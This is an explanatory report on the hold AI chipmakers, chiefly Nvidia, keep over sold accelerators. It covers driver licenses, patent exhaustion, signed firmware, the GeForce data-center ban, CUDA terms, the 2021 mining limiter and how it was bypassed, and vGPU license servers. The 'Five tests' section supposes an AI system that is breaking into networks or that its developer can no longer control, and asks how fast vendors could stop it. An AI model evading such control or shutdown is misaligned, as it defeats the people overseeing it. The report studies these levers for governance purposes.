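# What AI chipmakers can do about accelerators they have already sold

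## What a chipmaker still controls after a sale

An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to run the arithmetic of AI models fast. Nvidia, the largest vendor, reported $89.0 billion of data-center revenue for the quarter to July 2026; AMD is a smaller rival. The buyer of a chip owns it and may run, resell or store it. The vendor keeps some influence because the chip needs the vendor's software and because most buyers also want repairs, updates and a place in the queue for next year's chips. Since 2017, vendors have used that influence to try to keep gaming cards out of data centers, to withdraw from a sanctioned country and to deny support to people who bought from smugglers.

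### Sale, license and service

The vendor cannot take back a chip it has sold, but it only licenses the driver, firmware and libraries used with it. The buyer gets permission to use a copy of this software, and the vendor keeps ownership. An accelerator needs a driver, the program on the server through which other programs use the chip, and firmware, which runs on the accelerator itself. Most AI work also relies on libraries, which are collections of ready-made mathematical routines.

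That permission has conditions. In the February 2025 version of its driver license, Nvidia calls the grant "revocable" and ends it automatically, without notice, if the user breaks any term or sues Nvidia over the software. The user must then stop using the driver and destroy every copy. The driver and firmware may run only on Nvidia's chips, and nobody may offer commercial hosting with the software unless Nvidia has expressly allowed it. (Another clause bars the drivers for GeForce gaming cards from data centers.)

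Support, repair and hosted computing are services that last only as long as someone has a contract for them. The driver license creates no duty to support or fix the driver, so customers who want help pay for it separately. Under Nvidia's May 2026 license for its paid enterprise software, a subscription includes support and updates (Nvidia, 2026). The license also lets Nvidia suspend the software over an unpaid bill, audit the customer, normally no more than once a year, and terminate the agreement for a material breach. If the breach can be fixed, the customer has thirty days to fix it before Nvidia may terminate. Nvidia also runs its own cloud services, for which it contracts directly with customers.

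A chipmaker can end a service by no longer providing it, but software already installed can keep running after its license ends.

### From Nvidia to an AI developer

CoreWeave is a neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out accelerators. The first buyer of an accelerator that ends up there may well be a server maker. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* lists server makers, system integrators and distributors among the company's direct customers. The first buyer can also be far from the end customer. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, the company estimated that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many server makers are based, was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

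Suppose Nvidia sells an accelerator to Dell, which builds it into a server and sells the server to CoreWeave. Dell supplied the servers when CoreWeave put Nvidia's GB300 systems into commercial use in July 2025. CoreWeave is then the operator, the company that runs the machine. It keeps the chip and sells time on it. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes 43 data centers with over 850 megawatts of active power, and customers who mostly sign for several years and pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether they use it or not. Nine of the ten leading model providers rely on CoreWeave, according to *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*.

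The end user in this chain is the AI developer, which signs a contract with CoreWeave. Meta has a master services agreement, which CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator. Ordinary customers accept CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) when they open an account. Nvidia is not a party to either contract. The developer rents time on CoreWeave's machines instead of buying chips, so it has no reason to sign a contract with Nvidia.

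Nvidia's ordinary license for its driver software forbids commercial hosting, which neoclouds provide, so a neocloud needs a further license from Nvidia no matter who built its servers. Nvidia can therefore have a direct contract with an operator it has never sold a chip to.

Software is also the main exception at the end of the chain. A developer who installs an Nvidia program accepts Nvidia's license for it, and Nvidia (2018) wrote one specifically for cloud tenants. It covers the data-center driver inside a machine image, the bundle of software from which a rented machine starts. The license ends automatically if the tenant breaches it. Without an agreement with Nvidia, it forbids use in systems whose use or failure could be expected to threaten lives, such as military and nuclear systems. The license gives Nvidia a legal claim against a tenant who breaches it, but no way to cut the tenant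 off.

Nvidia requires its enterprise software customers to bind their own users to terms at least as protective as Nvidia's, and to help investigate and enforce those terms if a user breaks them. Enforcement therefore depends partly on a company that earns money from the user in question.

### Why the vendor cannot simply forbid a use

A patent entitles its owner to stop other people from using an invention. But under the American doctrine of patent exhaustion, a patent owner who sells an item uses up its patent rights in that item. So if Nvidia sells a chip on the condition that nobody ever uses it for some purpose, it cannot use its many patents to sue whoever does.

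The leading case is about printer cartridges. Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount of roughly 20 percent to customers who agreed by contract to use them once and not to give the empties to anyone but Lexmark. It also fitted each discounted cartridge with a microchip that prevented reuse. Other companies bought the empties anyway, bypassed the microchip, and refilled and resold the cartridges. Lexmark sued some of them for patent infringement in 2010. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark exhausted its patent rights in each cartridge when it sold it, no matter how clearly it had stated the restrictions. The court applied the same rule to cartridges Lexmark had sold abroad. Justice Ginsburg dissented only on that point, which matters for chips because vendors sell them all over the world.

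The ruling did not void Lexmark's contracts. The court said the restrictions "may have been clear and enforceable under contract law", but Lexmark had signed those contracts with its first customers, not with the companies that refilled the cartridges. Similarly, Nvidia can write conditions into its sale to Dell, and Dell can repeat them to CoreWeave, but those conditions do not bind someone who later buys the used chips from a broker.

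Vendors put their restrictions in the software because they can license software instead of selling it. In *Impression Products*, the court distinguished a sale from a license, which does not transfer title and so lets the patent owner give up only some of its rights. Copyright law similarly prevents the owner of a work from restricting the resale of a copy it has sold, which gives a vendor good reason to license its driver rather than sell it. A secondhand chip needs a driver as much as a new one does, so the license terms reach each new owner, which no condition in the original sale can do.

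The driver license still gives Nvidia only a legal claim, so Nvidia has to discover a breach and then act on it. The license sends most disputes to binding arbitration in California, though Nvidia keeps the right to ask a court in any country for an injunction to protect its intellectual property. Nvidia's right to demand that an operator delete a driver may be of little use in a country whose courts will not enforce it.

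### How updates reach a chip in a data center

Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* describes an update procedure for the DGX B200, a server that Nvidia sells under its own brand, that the operator carries out from start to finish. The operator downloads a firmware package from Nvidia's support portal and sends it to the server through either the server's operating system or the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that supervises the machine and has its own network address and password. New firmware for the tray that holds the GPUs takes effect only after the operator turns the system off and on again. Some other components must lose power completely, so the operator has to unplug the power supplies or cut the current from a remotely controlled power unit.

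When another company builds the server, Nvidia's firmware updates also pass through that company. Dell, for example, issues the firmware for Nvidia's H100 boards as a Dell update package, according to its support article *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail*. The updates are mostly routine. The July 2026 release for the B200 machine included security updates for the GPU tray and fixed a minor memory leak in the management controller (Nvidia, *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*).

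Nvidia publishes updates, and the operator decides whether and when to install them. Customers who pay for Nvidia's software can also decline updates. Nvidia encourages them to update and warns that skipping updates may cause compatibility problems, but does not require them to. Nvidia also supplies air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks, so accelerators that work there do not depend on regular contact with Nvidia.

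Refusing updates to a customer applies pressure slowly, because the chip keeps working with the driver and firmware it already has. The operator loses future security fixes and the performance gains that Nvidia advertises over the life of a system, and in time new AI software may require a driver that the operator cannot get. A large operator with good engineers could probably manage without updates for a long time.

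Signed firmware gives the vendor stronger control by letting it veto what firmware the chip runs. The vendor cryptographically signs each release with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before accepting the code. Nvidia states that an update to its network adapters, the cards that connect servers to one another, succeeds if it carries a valid signature from a key that the firmware already on the chip recognizes. Several package filenames in Nvidia's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* include the label "prod-signed". Where a chip enforces this kind of check, an operator cannot load its own firmware, or a version of Nvidia's with a restriction removed, unless it finds a way to defeat the check.

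A vendor that wanted to add a new limit to chips already in the field could sign a release containing it, but would then have to get operators to load that release, perhaps by bundling it with a security fix they badly need. Operators who suspected that the release contained a new limit could stay on the old version, whose signature does not ordinarily expire. The vendor would have an easier time if it had built in a way to disable the chips before selling them. Nvidia denies in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have one.

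### Five tests for a vendor's hold

The question of what a chipmaker still controls becomes urgent if an AI system running on sold chips turns out to be dangerous, for example because it is breaking into computer networks or its developer can no longer control it. Someone would need to stop particular machines within hours, perhaps minutes, and might have to do it without the developer's help. Because so few companies make these chips, the vendor is an obvious place to turn. Ending support would leave the system running. A vendor that could only shut down a whole cloud would hesitate, because that would also stop every other tenant's work.

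Five questions help to judge any hold that a vendor has, or that other people suppose it has:

1. Who must cooperate? The vendor may be able to act alone, or it may need an operator to install something, a server maker to pass it on, or a court to order it.
2. How fast does it act? A measure that bites when the customer next needs new chips is no use against an emergency this afternoon.
3. Can the vendor aim it at one user? Vendors tend to know the first buyer and often the operator. They seldom know which tenant is using which chip.
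4. Does a running chip stop? Many measures make the chip less useful later and leave today's work untouched.
5. What does it cost the vendor? It may lose sales, face claims for breach of contract, or teach its customers to buy elsewhere. A vendor may never use a power that costs this much.

If Nvidia treats an operator's driver license as terminated, the license ends at once, but the chips keep working until someone deletes the driver. The operator has to do that voluntarily or under a court order, which could take months to get. The measure affects the whole operator, and therefore all of its tenants. It also puts Nvidia in a dispute with one of its own customers.

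CoreWeave is much better placed to act. Its standard terms say it may suspend a customer's use of reserved machines immediately when it discovers a violation. CoreWeave runs the machines, so it needs no outside help, and it can suspend one account without affecting the others. If it also cancels the order, it must refund the unused part of the term, minus certain charges, but that is a small loss compared with a dispute with an entire cloud provider. A customer as large as Meta negotiates its own contract, which may give it more protection.

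However, the operator's power matters only if it is willing to use it, and some developers have no separate operator. Meta also runs Nvidia systems on its own premises, where it is both operator and end user, with no cloud company between it and Nvidia.

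## Nvidia's license ban on GeForce cards in data centers

In late 2017 Nvidia changed the license for the drivers that run its GeForce gaming cards and its Titan cards, a costlier line for enthusiasts. Under the new clause the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, which in practice meant mining cryptocurrency. Hosting companies and university labs had been buying these cards for AI work because they were cheap. They still owned the cards, but Nvidia no longer permitted them to use the latest driver in a data center.

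### When the clause appeared

Sakura Internet, a Japanese hosting company that rented out servers with Titan cards, gave the earliest date for the change. It told customers in a notice of December 21, 2017, that Nvidia had revised the terms on November 30. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) reproduces the notice in machine translation. The Register's article *Nvidia* instead puts the change around the new year. Its reporter found a copy of the license in Google's cache, dated December 31, that did not contain the clause.

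The clause must be older than that cached copy suggests, because people were already quoting it in December. An Ubuntu user came across it on Christmas Day while trying to download a driver from Nvidia's website, according to the Launchpad bug report *Wrong license information for NVidia proprietary driver* (2017). Nvidia kept the license at several web addresses (Sakura linked to one in Japanese and one in English), so it may have updated them at different times, or Google's copy may have been out of date. Sakura's notice is the only source for the exact date of November 30. Lambda, an American company that sells computers for AI work, gives the same date in its post *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* but takes it from Sakura.

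### Nvidia's reason and the price gap

Nvidia told The Register that it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for data centers, where machines run around the clock in crowded racks, and that it had added the clause to discourage "potential misuse". Its data-center cards at the time, the Tesla line, came with enterprise support, a guaranteed supply and a three-year warranty that covered data-center use. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reports that Nvidia also sent a statement to CNBC after customers complained on Reddit.

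The prices suggest that Nvidia also wanted data centers to buy its more expensive chips. A GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end gaming card, cost $699, while a Tesla V100 cost over $9,000, about thirteen times as much. The V100 was a much better chip, some twenty times as fast at the double-precision arithmetic that certain scientific simulations need. But a technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that much research data does not need that precision, and that most labs would happily accept that putting a consumer card in a server might void the warranty. If reliability had been Nvidia's main worry, a warranty exclusion would have dealt with most of it.

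The blockchain exception is also hard to reconcile with the stated reason, since cryptocurrency miners ran their cards at full load day and night. Fortune (2018) suggested that many people saw the cryptocurrency market as a bubble, and that Nvidia was happy to take short-term sales from it. A simpler commercial explanation is that miners were unlikely to pay $9,000 for a V100, while AI companies were more likely to. Banning miners would therefore have cost Nvidia sales without moving anyone to a more expensive card.

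### What the licenses forbid

Nvidia's February 2025 driver license deals with data centers in three consecutive clauses. Section 2.6 forbids users to bypass any technical limitation or authentication mechanism in the software. Section 2.7 contains the ban on commercial hosting described earlier and also forbids renting out the software. Section 2.8 covers only GeForce and Titan software. Users may run it only on GeForce or Titan cards "you own" and may not deploy it in a data center, and there is no longer an exception for blockchain.

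Another clause of the license lets users install Nvidia's drivers on infrastructure they own or lease, but for gaming cards section 2.8 limits this with the words "you own," which exclude tenants of hosting companies. Someone who rents a GeForce server and installs the driver therefore breaches the license, even if the building is not a data center. A host cannot avoid the problem by renting out a machine without the driver and letting the tenant install it.

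An older GeForce license, still on Nvidia's website in July 2026, contains the blockchain exception. A company that mines cryptocurrency on GeForce cards in its own data center therefore complies with that license but breaches the newer one. Presumably it is bound by whichever license it accepted when it downloaded its driver.

The two licenses also differ on customers who sue Nvidia. Under a clause headed "Defensive Suspension", the older license lets Nvidia suspend or terminate all the customer's rights while any legal proceeding against the company is pending, whatever the case is about. The 2025 license applies only to proceedings about the software, but it ends automatically when one is filed and has no provision for being restored. A hosting company that sued to have the data-center clause declared void would therefore lose its license by filing the suit.

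Such a company may fear losing its supply of GPUs more than losing a license. Tech4Gamers' *NVIDIA Seems To Be In Hot Water In Europe As Well* (2025) reports that Nvidia stopped supplying GPUs to ParTec, a German technology company, after ParTec sued Microsoft. The report gives little detail and comes from a gaming site, so it is weak evidence.

The February 2025 license does not stop a company from running data-center cards in its own data center, because section 2.8 does not apply to them. The 2018 license that Nvidia wrote for cloud tenants does not ban data-center use either, but it lets a tenant use the data-center driver only on the machines of the provider that supplied it. A lawsuit against Nvidia over the software ends this license too. Nvidia was still attaching this license to an agreement for cloud providers in 2023.

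### What ending a license does

In the preamble to the older GeForce license, Nvidia states that it sells the hardware but only licenses the software. Patent exhaustion would prevent Nvidia from using its patents to keep a sold card out of data centers, so the ban relies on copyright in the driver. Installing a program means copying it, and copying without the owner's permission is normally infringement. A user whose license ends loses the right to use the driver, but may keep the card or sell it to a gamer.

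Nvidia's license restricts data center use, but the driver can still run in a server rack. The 2025 license requires users to give Nvidia any information it reasonably requests to verify compliance. Nvidia's general license for cloud software requires tenants to keep records for three years after the license ends, and allows the cloud provider and Nvidia to exchange information about a tenant's use. Nvidia's enterprise software may also collect data to check for license breaches.

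Nvidia has wider grounds for ending the license for that enterprise software. Under the May 2026 license, it may end the agreement, with advance written notice, if a customer's use of the software breaks the law or if Nvidia reasonably judges that it must do so to comply with regulations. Customers get thirty days to fix a breach, but that period would not apply to a termination needed to comply with regulations, so Nvidia could act faster. The customer must then stop using the software, destroy its copies and, if Nvidia asks, certify in writing that it has done so, though Nvidia would be relying on the customer's word.

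### What counts as a data center

None of the GeForce licenses defines "datacenter". When The Register asked for a definition, Nvidia's spokesperson replied that "there are many different types of data centers" and described the typical one as a larger deployment, often in racks of several servers, that gives many users access to GPUs that are always on. Nvidia contrasted this with PCs and small local networks used for company and academic research. It also said it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial uses, or other research uses below data-center scale, but the license contains no such exemption.

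Lambda guessed that the ban would cover a warehouse full of servers but not a small rack in an office server room. Many installations fall between the two. A university might have forty GeForce cards in racks in a machine room, always on and shared by several departments. Nvidia's description of a data center fits that room fairly well, but so does its promise to leave researchers alone, so it is unclear whether the ban covers it.

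Artists who used GPUs to render images had the same difficulty. Phantom107 (2017), in *New NVIDIA EULA prohibits GTX/Titan cards in datacenters*, asked on the forum of the rendering program Octane whether linked computers with GeForce cards counted as a data center. A member of Octane's team quoted a definition from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, and concluded that the ban was about cloud providers. But the definition covers any physical complex of servers, network equipment and storage that provides application, compute or storage services, not just those that rent out machines. Phantom107, who was building a website that would render images on its own GeForce machines, decided that the plan was safe, though under that definition it might not have been.

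### Whether older drivers keep older terms

After speaking to its lawyers, Lambda thought that drivers released before November 30, 2017 should still be fine to use in a data center and that the new terms would apply to later ones. But an Ubuntu user found conflicting licenses for an older driver, version 384.90, which the user had installed from Ubuntu's own package on a server with a GeForce GTX 1080 at the German host Hetzner. The license file in the package did not contain the data center clause, but Nvidia's download page for the same version showed the new license. The user asked whether to shut the server down.

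Nvidia's letter to Sakura concerned customers who had downloaded the GeForce driver on or after December 7, 2017, which suggests that the company applied the ban according to the date of the download. A copy downloaded before the ban would then keep its earlier terms, even if the identical file came with the ban a month later. This seems the better reading in general, since a license is an agreement about a particular copy and the user can only agree to the terms offered at the time.

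The license terms on old driver copies have mattered less each year. A driver from 2017 cannot run a card from 2025, so anyone who buys a new GeForce card has to accept a newer license. Nvidia did not need to change the old terms, because buyers replaced their old drivers when they upgraded their cards.

### Whether the clause would hold up in court

No court in the United States, Germany or Japan appears to have ruled on the clause. The licenses are governed by Delaware law and send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so an arbitrator could have ruled on the clause without leaving a public record. General law gives some idea of how a court might decide.

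American courts have often enforced standard software licenses, notably in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 appeals-court decision about terms packed inside a software box. It is less certain that breaching such a license also infringes copyright. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), which concerned a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a breach is infringement only if the broken term limits the license itself and the forbidden conduct involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Nvidia apparently drafted its wording with that kind of distinction in mind, since "not licensed for" reads as a limit on the license. A data center operator could answer that a computer's location has nothing to do with copying. Nvidia would probably have the stronger argument in the US, though not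 by much.

The clause looks weaker in Germany. German courts can strike out standard terms that put the other side at an unreasonable disadvantage, even between businesses, and they read unclear terms against the company that wrote them. The license does not define "datacenter", which gives a buyer an obvious ground for challenging it. The buyer could also argue that Nvidia first disclosed the restriction on the driver download page, after the sale of a card that cannot work properly without the driver. However, in 2002 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a clause that charged customers extra to run time-limited software on a more powerful computer, and Nvidia's restriction is a similar way of charging business users more.

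Japan added rules on standard terms to its Civil Code in 2020. The rules generally bind a customer to such terms but exclude those that harm the customer one-sidedly and contrary to good faith. They were not yet in the Code in December 2017, when Sakura had to decide what to do about a letter from its supplier.

### Sakura's suspension, and the cards still for rent

Sakura Internet had only recently started to rent out its GPU servers by the hour. Its press release *さくらインターネット、「高火力コンピューティング」を時間課金で提供開始* (April 2017) offers the "Quad GPU" server for deep learning from ¥267 an hour and lists students, researchers and startups among the intended customers. The servers in question used the Titan X. In its letter, Nvidia claimed that downloading the GeForce driver onto them infringed its right of reproduction under copyright, and asked Sakura to stop offering the Quad GPU model to the customers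 concerned.

On December 21, three weeks after the license changed, Sakura suspended new orders for both Titan X models. It told customers that it was still examining Nvidia's claim with experts, so it had not conceded the legal point. The notice did not announce a shutdown of servers already in use. Sakura kept offering machines with Tesla cards, and its dependence on Nvidia for those must have made a fight less attractive. Its April 2025 price list for the same series, *高火力シリーズ 仕様一覧* (Sakura Internet, 2025), includes V100 cards but no Titan X, though the Titan X would have been obsolete by then anyway.

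The letter to Sakura is the only known enforcement of the clause, and there is no known lawsuit. Nvidia told The Register that it would work case by case with any unlicensed users it learned of, and it asked anyone in doubt to contact its enterprise sales department. Some users may have resolved the matter privately by buying Tesla cards or getting permission.

Hetzner, the worried Ubuntu user's hosting provider, has since moved away from gaming cards. By March 2026, the servers listed on its *Dedicated GPU Servers* page used cards from Nvidia's professional RTX range. There is no evidence that Nvidia asked for the change, and Hetzner may have wanted more memory per card.

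Other hosts still advertise GeForce cards openly. In April 2026 the German company Keyweb offered a server with a GeForce RTX 5070 Ti as AI hosting for €349 a month. The next machine up, with one of Nvidia's data-center cards, cost €590, though it also had a server processor and twice the main memory. The cloud company Cloudzy's Japanese page, *GPU VPS ホスティング*, listed the GeForce RTX 5090 and 4090 with Nvidia's CUDA programming platform already installed. Either company may have a private agreement with Nvidia. If not, Nvidia has apparently taken no action against them, though it could find them with a web search.

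Nvidia can still choose to enforce the clause later, because the 2025 license states that a failure or delay in enforcing a term does not waive it. A small host may decide to take that risk. A large cloud company or server maker has more to lose, since it also wants Nvidia's data-center chips, and the clause may have been enough to keep such companies from building on gaming cards at scale. That deterrence would be the clause's most valuable effect for Nvidia, but it is hard to prove that these companies would otherwise have launched such products.

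### The CUDA terms against translation layers

Nvidia also uses license terms to make it harder for customers to switch to another maker's chips. Much AI software relies on CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's GPUs. A translation layer is software that lets a CUDA program run on a different chip, such as one from AMD. It may supply a substitute library that handles the program's calls to CUDA and passes the work to the other chip, or it may convert code that Nvidia's tools have already compiled into instructions for the other chip.

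Nvidia's May 2026 enterprise license restricts both substitute libraries and the conversion of compiled code. Section 8.10 forbids customers from replacing Nvidia components in the licensed software with other software that implements Nvidia's programming interfaces, as a substitute library does. Section 8.11 forbids them from decompiling, disassembling or reverse engineering the output of Nvidia's development kits, such as the CUDA toolkit. Converting compiled code generally involves decompiling or disassembling it, so the clause would restrict most converters. Nvidia's separate license for the toolkit has contained a similar rule against reverse engineering the output to translate it for other companies' chips.

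These terms leave developers considerable freedom. A developer who has a program's original source code can rewrite it for AMD, or compile it with another company's tools, without using any output from Nvidia's tools. Section 8.10 protects Nvidia's own software packages, so it does not obviously stop a customer from running an independent program on a substitute library. The license also binds only people who have accepted it, so Nvidia would have to rely on copyright or patents against an outsider who wrote such a library without using Nvidia's software. The copyright claim would be uncertain after *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court held that Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface was fair use.

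European law also limits the ban on decompiling. Lawful users may decompile a program when that is indispensable to making an independently created program work with it, and a contract cannot remove that right. Nvidia's general cloud license exempts reverse engineering that the applicable law specifically requires Nvidia to permit. The reverse-engineering clauses in the May 2026 enterprise license have no such exemption, so a European customer who wanted to move compiled CUDA programs to AMD chips would have to rely on the statute and argue that translation for a rival's chip counts as interoperability.

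## Limits enforced by software: the mining limiter and virtual GPU licenses

The GeForce driver did not enforce the ban on data center use, but Nvidia built limits into the software of two other products. In 2021 it sold gaming cards designed to slow down when used to mine cryptocurrency. Its virtual GPU software, which divides one card among several virtual machines, slows down any virtual machine that lacks a valid license.

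### Gaming cards that mined at half speed

Miners earned ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, by making their cards repeat one calculation with different inputs until a result happened to win a reward. A card's hash rate is the number of attempts it makes per second, so halving it roughly halved a miner's income. Gaming cards were good at this calculation. Nvidia's newest models had been selling out even before mining profits surged in early 2021, according to Broekhuijsen's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*.

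On February 18, 2021, a week before the GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia announced that its drivers would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate by around 50 percent. Wuebbling explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) that the aim was to get GeForce cards to gamers. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of chips, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP). These had no display outputs and did not meet the GeForce specification, so Nvidia argued that selling them would not reduce the supply of gaming cards.

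Nvidia had exempted miners from its data-center ban in 2017. By 2021 miners were competing with gamers for scarce cards, and Nvidia had a separate product to sell them, a card without display outputs. Miners would struggle to resell these cards to gamers, which presumably suited Nvidia, since used mining cards compete with new gaming cards.

The limiter slowed only mining that used Ethereum's algorithm or a close relative of it, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*. Mining could still be profitable. Broekhuijsen put the RTX 3060's potential earnings at up to $7 a day. At that rate, the card would have earned back its $329 list price in 47 days, before electricity costs, although few people could buy one at that price.

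Ethereum was an unusually easy target for a limiter. Every miner had to run the same published calculation, because the network rejected any other answer, so Nvidia knew exactly what to look for. Still, one reader commenting under Broekhuijsen's article feared that the driver would mistake 3D rendering for mining. AI work would be much harder to classify. Training a model that helps people break into computers uses largely the same matrix arithmetic as training one that translates recipes, so a driver that detects only the arithmetic would have little basis for distinguishing them.

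### Driver, firmware and chip

Nvidia's spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said on Twitter that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware stopped users from removing the mining limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. A limit in the driver alone would have been easy to remove, since a miner could have edited the driver or installed an older one.

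Nvidia did not explain the handshake in detail. It probably added a step to the signature checks that data-center firmware goes through. In this step, the firmware and driver would each confirm that the other was genuine before the card ran at full speed. If a miner altered any one part, the check would fail.

Nvidia applied the limit only to new products. PC Gamer quoted the company in its headline, *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. Someone who already owned an RTX 3080 could therefore update the driver and keep mining at full speed. In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate", so two cards of the same model could mine at very different speeds depending on when they were made. It left the top model, the RTX 3090, unrestricted.

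This policy helped Nvidia avoid a dispute with existing customers. Buyers of the limited cards knew about the limit, or could have known. If an update had halved the mining speed of cards already sold, their owners could reasonably have complained that Nvidia had taken away something they had paid for.

### How the limit failed

Claims that miners had beaten the limiter appeared within weeks. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* covered a report of an RTX 3060 making 45 million attempts per second, but the card was apparently mining a different currency with an algorithm called Octopus, which the limiter had never covered. TechRadar noted that Nvidia could add Octopus in a later driver, but expected that doing so would cause legal problems because people had bought the cards on the understanding that only Ethereum was affected.

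The limiter's first real failure was Nvidia's own mistake. In mid-March 2021 the company admitted that a driver it had released for developers contained internal code that removed the limit on the RTX 3060 "in some configurations", according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. The handshake didn't prevent this because the driver came from Nvidia and presumably passed every check, since a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the issuer signed the right code.

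Nvidia also could not recall the copies of the developer driver that people had downloaded. It restored the limiter in driver 466.27, but owners who had the developer driver could decline the update. Nvidia then required the new driver for RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May, which kept later buyers from using the old one, but cards already sold could still run it and avoid the limit.

Mining programs written by outsiders recovered part of the lost speed during 2021, and in May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released software that restored full Ethereum speed on most of the limited cards. By then the limiter had worked, with gaps, for a little over fourteen months. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter lasted for roughly three quarters of the time it could have mattered.

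How many cards the limiter saved for gamers is hard to tell, because cards stayed scarce through 2021 and miners could still make money on a limited card. Still, it lasted fourteen months, which is respectable given that thousands of people had a daily financial reason to break it. A vendor trying to restrict AI developers would face opponents with far more money than the typical miner, and one working bypass would probably spread to every card of the same type.

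### How a virtual machine borrows a license

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others like it. A GPU normally serves one machine at a time, but Nvidia's virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines share one. This suits a hospital or university with a few expensive cards and many people who each need part of one.

Nvidia sells this software by subscription and enforces payment with license servers. The customer's administrator copies a file, the client configuration token, into each virtual machine. The token contains the address of the license server and is valid for twelve years by default. When the machine starts, it contacts the server and borrows a license from the pool that the customer has bought. It renews the license while it runs and normally returns it when it shuts down.

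Most customers can choose who runs the license server. Nvidia hosts and fully manages a cloud version, which customers cannot even restart. A customer can instead run a server in its own data center with no connection to Nvidia. The administrator then downloads a file of licenses from Nvidia's portal and uploads it to the server by hand. Under Nvidia's version 3.4 rules, the file is valid for three years from the day it is downloaded.

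For a virtual machine with no network connection, Nvidia supplies a "node-locked" license, a file that the administrator installs on the machine. Nvidia ties the file to the hardware address of the machine's network adapter. The administrator has a year by default to install the file, and the license then works until the customer's paid term ends.

Under the current rules on Nvidia's *Licensing* page, a virtual machine that starts without a license runs at full speed for twenty minutes, after which its computing performance drops to an idle level. A machine that had a license but lost contact with the license server has seven days by default if it uses Nvidia's cloud service. Customers that run their own server can set the period themselves. The machine then slows down, but it returns to full speed as soon as it gets a valid license.

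Release 16, an older branch of the software, restricts unlicensed machines in two stages. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for that release, programs that use CUDA slow down after twenty minutes and stop working after twenty-four hours. The software also caps the display at 15 frames per second and later at 3. License loans in release 16 last one day by default instead of seven. Nvidia's current page for AI computing mentions no second stage, but the slowdown to idle speed is enough to effectively stop a training job.

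### An outage hour by hour

Suppose a university runs its own license server and sets it to lend licenses for one day. It sets the renewal period to 20 percent of that time, the figure in Nvidia's example, so each virtual machine tries to renew its license every 4.8 hours. A researcher starts a virtual machine at 08:00 on Monday, and at 14:00 a network fault cuts it off from the server.

| Time | Event | Speed |
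|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | The machine starts and borrows a license valid until 08:00 on Tuesday | Full |
| Monday 12:48 | It renews, and the license now runs until 12:48 on Tuesday | Full |
| Monday 14:00 | The network fault begins | Full |
| Monday 17:36 | The next renewal fails, with 19.2 hours left on the license | Full |
| Tuesday 12:48 | The license expires | Slows down |
| Tuesday 15:00 | Engineers fix the network and the machine borrows a new license | Full |

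The researcher notices nothing for almost 23 hours after the fault. If the machine had been restarted on Monday evening, it would have slowed down after only twenty minutes, because a machine normally needs to reach the license server when it starts. Nvidia offers an "offline lease" setting that lets a machine keep its license while it is switched off, which would probably have prevented this.

The same arithmetic shows how quickly Nvidia could act against a customer by refusing to renew. If a loan lasts for time *L* and the machine renews it after a fraction *r* of that time, the machine keeps running for between (1 − *r*)*L* and *L* after the server starts to refuse. With a seven-day loan and renewal at 20 percent, that is 5.6 to 7 days. Release 16 also permits loans as short as ten minutes, which would shorten the delay to between eight and ten minutes.

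However, short license loans would hurt honest customers. If loans lasted ten minutes, a fifteen-minute network fault would slow every virtual machine in the building. Nvidia chose long defaults because the system exists to collect subscription fees, and the company loses very little money when a customer computes for an extra week without paying.

Paying customers can have licensing failures even with the long defaults. Nvidia's *Licensing Issues* describes machines that borrow a license on the last day of a subscription term and then fail to renew it, so Nvidia advises customers to borrow at least a day earlier. A wrong clock, a firewall setting, or starting more machines than the customer has licenses for can also leave a virtual machine unlicensed. These faults are ordinary in office computing, but each would be expensive if a license governed an entire AI data center.

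### Which AI work needs a license server

AI work that runs on Nvidia's vGPU for Compute, a type of virtual GPU, needs a license server. Customers get vGPU for Compute through AI Enterprise, Nvidia's paid suite of AI software. The suite does not cover the graphics types of virtual GPU, which a customer planning to use H200 accelerators asked about in the developer forum thread *Does NVIDIA AI Enterprise include vWS, vPC, or vApps licenses*. A company that also wants virtual workstations must license them separately.

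License enforcement does not appear to affect training run directly on a server without virtual machines, known as running on bare metal. An operator can install the ordinary data-center driver and run CUDA programs without setting up a license server. Nvidia's current page describes software enforcement only for virtual machines with virtual GPUs. The release 16 guide does list bare-metal uses, but only for graphics. The software enforces the license for professional 3D graphics, while Nvidia relies on the contract alone for ordinary office applications. The guide has no entry for AI computing on bare metal, though Nvidia does not expressly exempt it either.

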